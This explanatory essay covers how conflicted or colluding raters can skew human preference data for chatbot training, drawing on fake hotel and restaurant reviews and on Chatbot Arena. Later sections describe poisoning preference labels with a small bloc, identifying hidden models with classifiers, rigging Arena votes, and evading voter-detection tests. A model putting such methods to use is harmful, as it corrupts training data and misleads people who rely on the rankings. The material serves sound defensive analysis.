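# Conflicted and Colluding Raters in Human Feedback Data

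## How raters' choices become a model's training signal

Human feedback data are records of people's judgments about an AI model's output. Developers use them to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. In the broad sense, a rater is anyone whose judgment enters a dataset, whether they are judging a chatbot's answer, a hotel or a company's accounts.

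The method assumes that raters report what they think, but some have reasons not to. A conflicted rater stands to gain or lose from the verdict, or is paid based on something other than judging truthfully. Colluding raters coordinate their verdicts. Sometimes the whole group is one person running fake accounts, also called Sybils, that look like independent raters.

### From two answers to a score

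Developers ask raters for judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another offers sympathy first and then suggests a single quick run-through. Both replies are sensible, and no program can check which is better. People usually prefer one, though, and comparing two answers is far easier than writing a good one.

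Training starts from a preference dataset, in which each record holds a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice between them. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the rater chats with the model and then chooses between two possible replies. That project used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with no option for a tie. Before training, the developers reduced each rating to a single bit, A or B, so slight and strong preferences counted the same. When both answers are wrong, the rater may pick the less wrong one, and the model can still learn from that choice.

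To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a score *r* and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 0.4 gives A about a 60% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The formula can also be used to estimate the lead from raters' choices. If 60% of raters choose A, the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.405.

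A table of such scores would cover only the answers that people have already compared, and developers need scores for answers nobody has seen yet. So they train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number. For each record in the dataset, the training program scores the chosen answer and the rejected one and computes a penalty:

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

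If the chosen answer already leads by 3, the penalty is about 0.05. If it trails by 3, the penalty is about 3.05, and the program changes the reward model's parameters to reduce the penalty. This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out. The penalty has no term for the rater, so the same choice has the same effect on the reward model whether it came from a careful expert or someone with a grudge.

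Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. In the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, developers first teach a raw language model to answer questions. They then collect preferences and fit the reward model to them. In the last stage, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, with a strength usually written as λ or β, keeps the language model close to its starting point.

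That last stage can greatly magnify small leads. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the ideal result, in which training multiplies the odds of the model giving answer A over answer B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$. With λ = 0.1, chosen only for illustration, a 60–40 split among raters (a lead of $r_A - r_B = 0.405$) multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 58. Real training falls short of this ideal, but its effect runs in the same direction. A modest majority among raters can lead the model to give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, so it matters which side has the majority.

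Developers know that the reward model is only a stand-in for what they want. Lambert describes how, during long training, the reward model's score can keep rising while the answers get worse. This happens with honest raters too.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference dataset, making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. It solves the same mathematical problem as RLHF more simply, but depends just as much on honest ratings.

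### Who the raters are

Professional workforces produce the preference data behind the most popular models. Developers usually buy this data from vendors rather than recruit raters one by one. In Lambert's example of a smaller purchase, the developer pays roughly $500,000 for six weeks of work and receives a new batch every week. Buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions that cover many corner cases. The buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because their quality is poor. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

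Some subjects, such as mathematics and programming, need expert raters, and demand for their work is so high that buyers have to book it weeks ahead. Other raters are volunteers, such as visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

Ordinary users are also raters, though they often don't think of themselves that way. ChatGPT has shown users two replies side by side and asked which they prefer. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures per request, and the company trains on the ones people select. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists feedback from such buttons in its account of user data. A company may use these clicks for training or only to compare its own models, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

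In 2022 and 2023, human ratings were central to the last stages of training. Two other signals have since taken over much of that role. One comes from tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g". Reinforcement learning on such tasks now attracts most of the new work in the field. The other is AI feedback, in which a language model compares the responses. Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a judgment from a strong AI model at less than a cent.

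Developers still use human ratings despite the AI alternatives. Machine-written text has largely replaced human writing as example answers for a model to imitate, but Lambert's *Lecture 7*, a 2026 lecture from a course on these methods, describes the situation for preference data as "mixed". Academic studies find that AI judges do about as well as people, yet the leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials used in the model's later training. Nobody has published the exact balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models.

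Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. For example, AI judges tend to prefer their own answers. Some researchers therefore recommend sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model.

If developers follow that advice, human raters end up with the questions that have no answer key, which are also the ones where a false answer is hardest to catch. With fewer human labels, each one matters at least as much and may well matter more.

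### Error, stakes, pay and collusion

Many wrong or odd-looking labels are given in good faith. A tired rater may misread an answer, or two careful raters may disagree about whether a panicking user needs sympathy or a short list of steps, without either being mistaken.

A rater has a stake in the outcome when they want one answer to win whatever its merits. Examples include an AI company employee who votes on a public ranking of models and a hotel owner who reviews a competing hotel. The stake need not be financial. Someone who wants chatbots to be briefer has a reason to vote for the shorter answer even when the longer one is plainly better, because the reward model will generalize that preference to other questions.

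An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat preference training as an implicit election. The formula for fitting scores also works as a rule for counting votes, and in some analyses it amounts to the Borda count, in which an option earns points for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Voters can game most counting rules by misreporting their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about reward models. When raters want different things, pooling their comparisons into one score can give them a reason to misreport their preferences.

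Pay can distort raters' judgments even when they have no interest in which answer wins. A contractor who earns a fixed sum per comparison makes the most money by clicking quickly. If the platform keeps the workers who agree most often with a reviewer, it makes sense for them to guess what the reviewer will say. These raters don't intend to corrupt a model, but the records no longer show what they thought of the answers.

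Colluding raters give verdicts that look independent but come from a common plan. They may have a stake of their own, or a buyer may pay them for a particular verdict. They have the advantage of numbers over a lone liar, and they also agree with one another perfectly, which quality checks often treat as a good sign. They would be easier to spot with a record of who made each judgment and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets open to analysis often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater.

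### Why honest errors fade and a bloc does not

If honest raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, chance will typically move the result by no more than about five percentage points with 100 raters, and half a point with 10,000. Random errors favouring A and those favouring B offset each other more completely as the number of raters grows.

Careless clicks offset one another only in part. Suppose one sixth of the labels come from people who click at random. Half of those labels go to A and half to B, so the overall share for A drops from 60% to 58.3%, and A's fitted lead in the reward model drops from about 0.41 to 0.34. The reward model still ranks A first, and no amount of purely random clicking will push A below B in a large enough sample.

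If a bloc that always picks B replaces the random clickers, A's fitted lead falls to zero. Out of every 100 honest labels, 60 go to A and 40 to B, so 20 labels from the bloc make the count 60 to 60. Those 20 labels are one sixth of the total, the same share the random clickers had. With a few more labels from the bloc, the reward model will score B higher.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the general form. If a fraction *f* of the labels comes from raters whose chance of choosing A differs from the honest chance by δ, the overall share for A moves by *f* × δ. For the bloc, δ is −0.6, because its members choose A 0% of the time instead of 60%. With *f* at one sixth, the share moves by −0.1, from 60% to 50%. This shift doesn't depend on the total number of labels, so collecting ten times as much data from the same mix of raters would still give a share of about 50%, with less random error.

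The paper's hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain, for instance after weeks of reading about violence and self-harm, may come to favour a certain kind of comforting answer. Many raters could lean the same way without fraud or conspiracy, so lopsided data do not prove collusion.

When raters share conditions, a dataset can contain less independent information than its size suggests. If raters work in groups of *n* and judgments within each group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. For example, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones if we assume groups of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate chatbot answers, and the size of the effect in real training is unknown.

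The price of a tie depends heavily on how divided the honest raters are:

| Honest raters who prefer A | Bloc labels needed per 100 honest ones | Bloc's share of labels on the subject | Share of the whole dataset, if the subject makes up 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 9.1% | 0.09% |
| 60% | 20 | 16.7% | 0.17% |
| 75% | 50 | 33.3% | 0.33% |
| 90% | 80 | 44.4% | 0.44% |

The last column is the worrying one because a bloc may care about only one subject, such as a particular company or a disputed political question. A sixth of all labels in a large commercial dataset would be a lot, but a sixth of the labels on one subject can be very few. If 1,000 records in a dataset of 100,000 concern that subject, about 833 honest labels might split 500 to 333 in favour of A, and 167 labels for B from the bloc would make the result 500 to 500. Those 167 labels are about 0.17% of the dataset, or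 one record in 600, so anyone checking the quality of the whole collection would have very little to notice. In computer security, labels deliberately falsified to change what a model learns are called poisoned labels, and their share of the dataset, here 0.17%, is the poisoning rate.

This arithmetic doesn't account for the way a reward model applies what it has learned from one subject to others. Thousands of honest labels on neighbouring questions might therefore support A, but this generalization might also spread the bloc's influence further than it intended. The arithmetic also leaves out raters' access to the subject. A contractor who judges whatever the platform sends may never see it, while a user with a thumbs-down button can raise it every day. Developers also discard records they distrust. How small a minority can sway an actual reward model has to be determined by experiment,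 and researchers have tested this in the laboratory with labels they falsified themselves.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from outside AI

Those experiments can show what a bloc could do, but not whether anyone has done it. To find out, researchers would need a deployed model's preference data and some record of who supplied each judgment, and companies keep both private. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. Ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices are no easier to inspect. Researchers have therefore mostly simulated the manipulation of AI feedback, with partial exceptions such as public leaderboards.

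Review platforms and auditing are much better documented. Hotel reviews are public and show a date and an account name, and someone else can remeasure what an auditor reports. Economists have used these records and repeat measurements to estimate how much manipulation occurs in the field, who does it, and what happens when the rules change. The raters they study judge hotels, sellers and factories, so the economists' percentages will not transfer directly to chatbots, but the incentives are familiar. Hotel reviews also allow a natural comparison between websites that accept reviews from anyone and those that accept them only from guests who have booked a room.

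## Hotels and restaurants that review themselves and their rivals

In 2011 Tripadvisor accepted hotel reviews from anyone with an e-mail address, while Expedia accepted them only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. A hotel owner could therefore post a fake positive review on Tripadvisor for free, but had to book a room and pay by credit card to post one on Expedia. That transaction also gave Expedia a good idea of who was behind the review.

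Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, used this difference to measure cheating without deciding whether any particular review was fake. That is a big advantage, because people are bad at spotting fakes. Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, print two glowing reviews of the Hilton Chicago, one of them fake, and leave the reader to guess which. In lie detection experiments, people typically do little better than chance.

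### The same hotel on two websites

Mayzlin and her co-authors collected reviews of 2,931 hotels listed on both sites in American cities ranked 25th to 75th by population. They left out Las Vegas, where many reviewers review a hotel's casino without having stayed at the hotel.

The average hotel scored 3.52 stars on Tripadvisor and 3.95 on Expedia. One- and two-star reviews made up 25% of its total on Tripadvisor and 15% on Expedia. Rivals might have written the extra low ratings on Tripadvisor, but the two sites may also attract different people, so subtracting one site's ratings from the other's would be a misleading way to measure fake reviews.

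Unverified reviews can be harsher than verified ones even when no business wrote them. Anderson and Simester (2014), in *Reviews without a Purchase*, found that about 5% of the product reviews on a large retailer's website came from customers with no record of buying the item, and that these reviews were significantly more negative than the rest. More than 12,000 of the retailer's best customers had written such reviews. They averaged over 150 purchases each, so they were very unlikely to be working for a competitor.

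The economists therefore took a second difference, between hotels whose rivals had a strong motive to cheat and hotels whose rivals had a weak one. For attacks by neighbours, the simplest version is:

$$D = (T_{\text{near}} - E_{\text{near}}) - (T_{\text{alone}} - E_{\text{alone}})$$

Here *T* is the share of one- and two-star reviews on Tripadvisor and *E* is the share on Expedia. "Near" means another hotel is within half a kilometre, and "alone" means none is. As an invented example, suppose low ratings make up 26% of reviews on Tripadvisor and 15% on Expedia for hotels with a neighbour, and 23% and 14% for hotels without one. The gaps are 11 and 9 percentage points, so *D*, the difference between them, is 2 points.

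If Tripadvisor users are grumpier, they should be grumpier about both kinds of hotel. If hotels in crowded districts have worse rooms, their ratings should suffer on both sites. Both effects cancel out, leaving a surplus of complaints where a rival has a reason to post them, on the site where posting is easy. To detect self-praise, the same calculation uses five-star reviews and compares hotels by who owns them.

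The published estimates come from a regression that also holds constant the hotel's official star rating, age, type, location and city. Having a neighbour raises the gap in low ratings by 1.9 points on average. The effect depends on who the neighbour is:

| Characteristic | Change in the gap between Tripadvisor and Expedia, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| **One- and two-star reviews** | | |
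| Any hotel within 500 metres | +3.0 | 1.2 |
| An independent hotel among the neighbours | +1.7 | 0.9 |
| A neighbour whose owner has many hotels | −2.5 | 0.9 |
| **Five-star reviews** | | |
| The hotel is independent | +2.4 | 1.0 |
| The hotel's owner has many hotels | −3.1 | 0.8 |

The average hotel had 120 Tripadvisor reviews, of which 30 had one or two stars and 37 had five. The estimates imply that a hotel next door to an independent hotel with a small owner would get about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. They also imply that an independent hotel with a small owner would have about seven more fake five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. The method measures only differences between kinds of hotel, so it could not detect fake reviews that every hotel posted about itself in equal numbers.

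### Why small owners cheat more

A fake review helps one hotel, but getting caught can hurt every hotel the owner has. Archon Hospitality owned 41 hotels in the sample under several brand names. A fake positive review of its Fairfield Inn in Memphis wouldn't help its Hampton Inn there, but a scandal could damage the reputation of all 41. After an executive at Ireland's Lynch Hotel Group was found to have solicited positive reviews for one of its hotels, the Clare Inn, Tripadvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews from others in the group, although they didn't share a brand. Owners who run their own hotel also keep the profits, while an employee of a large company would take a risk for little reward.

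Mayzlin and colleagues put the argument into a small model of two competing hotels. The most profitable amount of self-praise for a hotel is

$$e = \frac{p}{2\delta t}$$

where *p* is the room price, δ is the damage if the hotel gets caught, and *t* measures how strongly guests prefer one hotel to the other for reasons unrelated to quality. Doubling the damage halves the faking. A small *t* means that guests will readily switch, which makes faking more profitable. The formula for attacks on the rival is the same, with a separate figure for the damage from being caught doing that.

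In the model, guests know how much faking to expect and discount ratings by exactly that amount, so they aren't fooled. Hotels still post fake reviews because guests would apply the same discount to an honest hotel and think it was worse than it is. A standard reward model doesn't discount ratings for expected faking.

The results for ownership are especially useful because guests can see a hotel's brand but usually don't know who owns the building. Tripadvisor users have no obvious reason to prefer Fairfield Inns that belong to small companies. Guests usually don't know which company manages a hotel either. When the economists added management companies to the analysis, they found that hotels run by a firm that manages many properties had a five-star gap 2.1 points smaller than other hotels.

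### Could differences in taste explain the results?

Tripadvisor users might still value some unmeasured quality of small, independent hotels, such as a chatty owner at the front desk, more than Expedia users do. That would give these hotels extra five-star reviews on Tripadvisor without any fraud.

One check is to look for effects where nobody has a motive to fake reviews. Hotels have no reason to give themselves one star or their neighbours five. Consistent with this, a hotel's own brand and ownership had no clear effect on its low ratings, and its neighbours' characteristics had no clear effect on its high ones.

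The paper also reports the analysis without the control variables. If adding the controls shrank an estimate a lot, accounting for unmeasured qualities might shrink it further. Adding them raised the basic neighbour effect from 1.2 points to 1.9, but cut both self-praise estimates by roughly half. Allowing for different tastes in each of the ten largest hotel brands reduced the effect of independence from 2.4 points to 0.8, too small to distinguish from zero. The ownership effect, at 1.9 points, was still distinguishable from zero.

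The evidence for attacks on neighbours is stronger than the evidence for self-praise, as the authors acknowledge. Using Orbitz, another booking site, instead of Expedia gave similar results, though some effects were smaller.

Tripadvisor (2025) attributes 54% of the fraud it found in 2024 to businesses, or people connected with them, praising their own business, so attacks on rivals made up less than half. It caught 2.7 million fraudulent reviews that year, roughly 9% of the 31.1 million submitted. The share was 2.1% in 2018, according to Tripadvisor's first report of this kind, and 4.4% in 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. These figures count only the fakes that Tripadvisor caught, and the company told NBC DFW that better detection accounts for a large part of the increase.

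### Yelp's filter as a measure of fraud

Restaurants have no obvious equivalent of Expedia, so *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) measured cheating differently. It used the reviews that Yelp's software flags as suspicious and filters out as a proxy for fraud. The software had filtered out roughly 16% of restaurant reviews, a share that had grown significantly over time. The filtered reviews tended to be more extreme than the rest, both positively and negatively.

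Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious favourable reviews when their reputation was weak, either from having few reviews or from recent bad ones. This fits the incentives, since another good review helps a restaurant with four reviews much more than one with four hundred. Chains cheated less than other restaurants. When competition increased, restaurants became more likely to receive suspicious unfavourable reviews.

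The two studies explain the honesty of chains differently. Luca and Zervas point out that chains benefit less from Yelp, while Mayzlin and colleagues emphasize how much a chain could lose if one branch gets caught. Both explanations are probably true. The hotel study provides better evidence for the second, because its results also hold for owners whom guests can't identify. If guests don't know who owns a hotel, the owner's reputation can't make its reviews less valuable.

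The obvious weakness of the Yelp study is that a suspicious review may be honest. Ott and his co-authors faced the same problem with a fake-review detector of their own. They trained it on 400 real reviews and 400 fakes, for which they had paid people a dollar each, and it was right about 90% of the time. A detector like that still flags many honest reviews. If it catches a share η of the fakes and correctly passes a share θ of the honest reviews, and it flags a share *f* of everything, the estimated share of fakes is

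$$\pi = \frac{f - (1 - \theta)}{\eta - (1 - \theta)}$$

In testing, the detector built by Ott and colleagues caught about 90% of fakes and passed 89% of honest reviews. If Yelp's software had those error rates and flagged 16% of reviews, only about 6% of all reviews would be fake. Outsiders don't know Yelp's real error rates, so this is only an illustration. Correcting for error rates this way is also fragile, because if the software flagged 10% of reviews, the estimated number of fakes would be negative. Ott and colleagues regularly got negative estimates and had to switch to a method that treats the error rates as uncertain.

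Mistakes spread evenly across restaurants would make the 16% figure inaccurate but would distort comparisons between restaurants less than uneven mistakes would. Suppose the software wrongly flagged many reviews from new accounts, and new restaurants attracted diners who had never written a review before. Restaurants with few reviews would then seem to cheat more even if they were honest. Such mistakes are a less plausible explanation for the finding about competition, because the software would have to start wrongly flagging more bad reviews just when a rival moved in.

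Luca and Zervas checked their results against businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting operation. These cases, which were identified without the filter, supported the main findings. The sting probably provides better evidence about businesses that buy praise than about those that attack their rivals, so the results on attacks depend more on the filter.

Yelp has since changed the software, but the share of reviews it declines to recommend still doesn't measure fraud. Yelp reports that in 2025 it made the software better at detecting reviews by people with undisclosed ties to a business and reviews with too little detail. The second group must include many honest people who write short reviews. The software declined to recommend 17% of the year's reviews, compared with 18% in Yelp's figures for 2024. The share removed by Yelp's staff rose from 3% to 11%, but that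 includes reviews that disappeared when Yelp closed accounts, and most of the accounts it closed in 2025 belonged to fake airline phone-support scams.

### What a booking requirement achieves

Ott and colleagues estimated that about 6% of five-star reviews of Chicago hotels on Tripadvisor were fake, compared with about 2% on Hotels.com, which required reviewers to have made a booking. They trust the ranking of the sites more than the percentages, since nobody knows the true rates. Excluding each reviewer's first review lowered the Tripadvisor estimate to about 5%, and excluding second reviews as well lowered it to about 4%. They warn that cheats could adapt if they learned of such a rule, presumably by writing a couple of harmless reviews first.

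Requiring a booking makes fake reviews harder to post, but it deters attacks on rivals more than self-praise. A hotelier has to pay a neighbour for a room before attacking the neighbour's hotel, but loses little more than the booking site's commission when booking a room in their own, although the booking still leaves a payment record. Sellers on Amazon can similarly refund people who buy and review their products. If some hotels also cheated on Expedia, comparing it with Tripadvisor probably understates the manipulation.

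Requiring reviewers to have booked through the site also shuts out honest guests who booked elsewhere. Hotels in the sample had nearly three times as many reviews on Tripadvisor as on Expedia. Orbitz accepted both verified and unverified reviews and marked which were which, but a site that does this still has to decide how much the unverified ones should count towards the average.

### Auditing an open channel of AI feedback

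Both studies suggest that businesses manipulate reviews more when they can gain more from it and less when it costs them more. For AI feedback, this means that false labels are most likely where someone can profit from a verdict and anyone can submit one for free.

The hotel method may suit preference data better than methods that look for suspicious wording, because a preference label may be a single click on A or B, with no text to examine. Mayzlin and colleagues also point out that a cheat can easily change the wording of a review but can't easily change who owns the neighboring hotel.

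Suppose a developer collects votes from the public and also employs raters whose identities it has checked. For pairs of answers in which only one praises a product currently on sale, it could measure how much more often the public chooses the praise than the employed raters do, then repeat the measurement for discontinued products, which nobody has much reason to promote. If the public just enjoys enthusiastic answers, the gap should be similar for both kinds of product. A larger gap for products still on sale would suggest manipulation.

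To do this, the developer would need a record of which channel each label came from and comparable pairs of answers in both channels. It would also have to decide, before looking at the votes, which subjects carry a strong motive. Hotels attract dozens or hundreds of reviews each, but a pair of chatbot answers may get only one label, so the developer would have to pool many pairs on the same subject. If opinion is split fairly evenly and the labels are independent, the standard error of *D* is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where *n* is the number of labels in each of the four groups. With 1,000 labels per group, that is 3.2 points. A bloc big enough to turn a 60% majority into a tie would shift the result by 10 points, which should be easy to see. An effect of 5 points, roughly what the hotel study found at the extremes, would take about 1,600 labels per group to reach two standard errors.

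An important difference between paid raters and hoteliers is that paid raters don't choose what they rate, whereas a hotelier can go straight to a rival's page. A search for hotel-style manipulation among contractors would therefore probably find little, even if their labels were poor for other reasons, such as rushing.

This lack of choice makes contractors more useful as a benchmark. The economists had to accept whatever reviews Expedia had, but a developer can send contractors the same pairs of answers the public has already judged. The contractors would be a benchmark only for bias caused by a stake in the outcome, not for accuracy in general. An identity check doesn't show that a rater read both answers, whereas a booking is evidence that the reviewer stayed at the hotel. Contractors also follow instructions that the public never sees. If those instructions discourage enthusiasm about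 products still being sold more than about discontinued ones, the method would wrongly count the difference as fraud.

Even a clear result would only show that the public votes on a subject were skewed, without identifying the false ones. The developer could give the public votes on that subject less weight or collect more labels from people it has checked. The closest match to Tripadvisor is Arena, where anyone can vote, including employees of the companies that make the models.

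## Chatbot Arena: votes by people with a stake in the ranking

Voters on Chatbot Arena aren't supposed to know which models they are comparing. The site picks two models at random and shows their names only after the visitor has voted. If the anonymity holds, employees of an AI company can't favour their own model, because they can't tell which one it is.

The site started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, and in January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena. At the time, it reported more than 5 million monthly users. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn their votes into one score for each AI model, rather than for each answer. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests. A 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 51.4%, so it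 takes a lot of votes to distinguish a lead that small from luck.

### Who gains from a high rank

A high rank gives a developer free publicity and is good for its investors. People who bet on the ranking can also gain from it, even if they have no connection to an AI company.

Arena has published many of the votes along with the questions and answers, so they can also serve as a preference dataset for training models. Developers can also collect the questions that visitors put to their models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. When they trained a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%.

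Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it can't show what would happen on the live site. That's fair, but the questions come from Arena, and the result suggests that developers can use the data to get better at answering what Arena's visitors ask. A false vote in such a dataset would be a poisoned label, and it could affect new models long after the ranking had changed.

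### Recognizing a hidden model

The models' anonymity is weak. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could identify a particular model from its answers, using 22 models. The team included researchers from Google and three members of Arena's staff.

Asking a model its name often identifies it, but Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the name. The researchers instead trained a simple classifier on sample answers to recognize each model's typical wording. With well-chosen questions, it could tell the target model from others more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

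They then simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard built from 1,670,250 real votes. When the classifier recognizes the target, the attacker votes for it, or against it to push it down. Otherwise, they don't vote. An interaction is any question the attacker submits, whether or not they vote.

| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth place to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
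| Second place to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| First place down to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Fifth place to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Last place (129th) to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many interactions because each pair is drawn from about 129 models, so the target appears in only roughly 1.5% of pairs. Models near the bottom of the ranking are easier to move because they have fewer votes. The last-placed model had 2,443 votes, while the one in fifth place had 47,703.

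The vote counts are probably too low. The simulated classifier mistakes another model for the target 5% of the time, which should produce roughly 10,000 misdirected votes over 206,000 interactions. The published figure of 3,127 is about what the target's real appearances alone would produce. The number of interactions is a more reliable measure of the effort involved.

### What an attack costs

Yangsibo Huang and her co-authors add up the cost of an attack like this:

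$$C = \lceil N/m \rceil \, c_{\text{account}} + N \, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

*N* is the number of actions, *m* is the number each account can perform before the site blocks it, and the three *c* terms are the prices of an account, an action and the classifier. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts.

If Chatbot Arena has no defences, an attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per action, so the classifier is almost the only expense. Buying sample answers from 30 models costs about $2.20 per question, so the 200 questions the researchers used cost about $440.

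Arena could make the attack much more expensive by ignoring votes on questions that someone has already used. The attacker would then need a new question for every interaction and, on the researchers' assumptions, new sample answers. Moving the fifth-placed model to first would cost 206,000 × $2.20, or about $453,000. Moving the second-placed model to first would cost $99,000.

Limiting the interactions per account also helps, but only if accounts are expensive. Suppose an account costs $1 and allows 100 interactions. To climb from fifth to first, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts, which would add $2,060 to the cost of the attack. If each account needed a $10 phone number and allowed only 20 interactions, the accounts would cost $103,000. (These prices are invented.) When the paper came out, Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and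 was adding logins and more CAPTCHAs.

I treat the $453,000 as an upper limit, since it assumes that a classifier trained on one question is useless for the next. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of 25 models had written an answer, and it was right almost 80% of the time on questions that weren't in its training data. Identifying a model is even easier for developers promoting their own, because they can keep records of what it writes.

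### Votes between two other models

Min and her co-authors also found a use for the pairs that don't include the target model. They counted over 190 models on the site, so a given model appeared in only about 1% of pairs, and an attacker who waited for it would waste nearly all their time.

Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another because the program fits them all together. Suppose the target is just behind a rival, and much of the rival's score comes from wins over a third model. The attacker votes against the third model whenever it is paired with a fourth. The third model's score falls, so the rival's earlier wins over it count for less, and the rival's score falls a little too. The target can then move ahead even though it was not in any of the matchups the attacker voted on.

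The main simulations tested the best case for the attacker, who knew which two models were in each pair. The attacker cast whichever vote most helped the target against the model directly above it. With 20,000 votes, this raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four places for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. The target climbed five or six places even when the researchers kept it out of every new pair. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to rely on a classifier to recognize them, the average gain was three to five places, depending on the method.

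Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank. The earlier attack typically needed 10,000 or more interactions to gain one place. The new attack needs fewer because nearly every interaction produces a useful vote. Large climbs still take thousands of votes, and the main experiments used weaker models such as Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-7B, so they are less informative about the contest for first place.

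### Catching a dishonest voter

One way to defend the ranking is to look for voters with very unusual tastes. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues propose a test that uses past votes to estimate how likely an honest person would be to make each choice. If those probabilities are $p_1$ to $p_n$ for a voter's *n* choices, the test statistic is

$$T = -2 \ln(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)$$

Surprising votes make *T* larger. The site flags a real voter as suspicious if fewer than 1% of simulated honest voters get a *T* at least as high as the real voter's.

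For example, suppose an account picks the weaker model four times in a row, in contests where honest voters do so 30% of the time. An honest voter would have a 0.81% chance (0.3⁴) of doing this, so the site would flag the account after its fourth vote. But the test can also flag up to 1% of honest users, which would be nearly 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the data. Those users cast only 3.5 votes each on average, so an attacker with many fake accounts could stop using each one after three votes without standing out.

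An attacker can also avoid detection with a single account by copying the public ranking. They vote for the target when it appears and otherwise vote as the published scores predict, so almost all of their votes look like everyone else's. In the researchers' experiments, the test caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but those who copied the ranking easily evaded it.

The proposed answer is to publish a ranking that is slightly wrong. Honest voters judge the answers in front of them, so their votes follow the true scores, while an attacker who copies the public ranking repeats its errors. The site knows both sets of scores and can calculate

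$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{votes, if the voter copies the published scores})}{P(\text{votes, if the voter is honest})}$$

A high ratio suggests a copycat. Adding more noise to the scores makes copycats easier to catch, but it also moves models further from their true places, which is a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to publish an accurate ranking.

Min and her co-authors tried the first test on their own attack. It detected the version that uses the full voting records, but when the attacker cast about 20% of the votes honestly, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. They also tried discarding every vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, but the target still gained at least six places. This rule also discards honest votes against those models, so it would make favourites look stronger than they are.

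### First place can depend on two votes

Even without manipulation, the top of the ranking can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Jenny Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how many votes they would have to delete to change the leader. In a published set of 57,477 Arena votes, they needed to delete only two, or about 0.003%.

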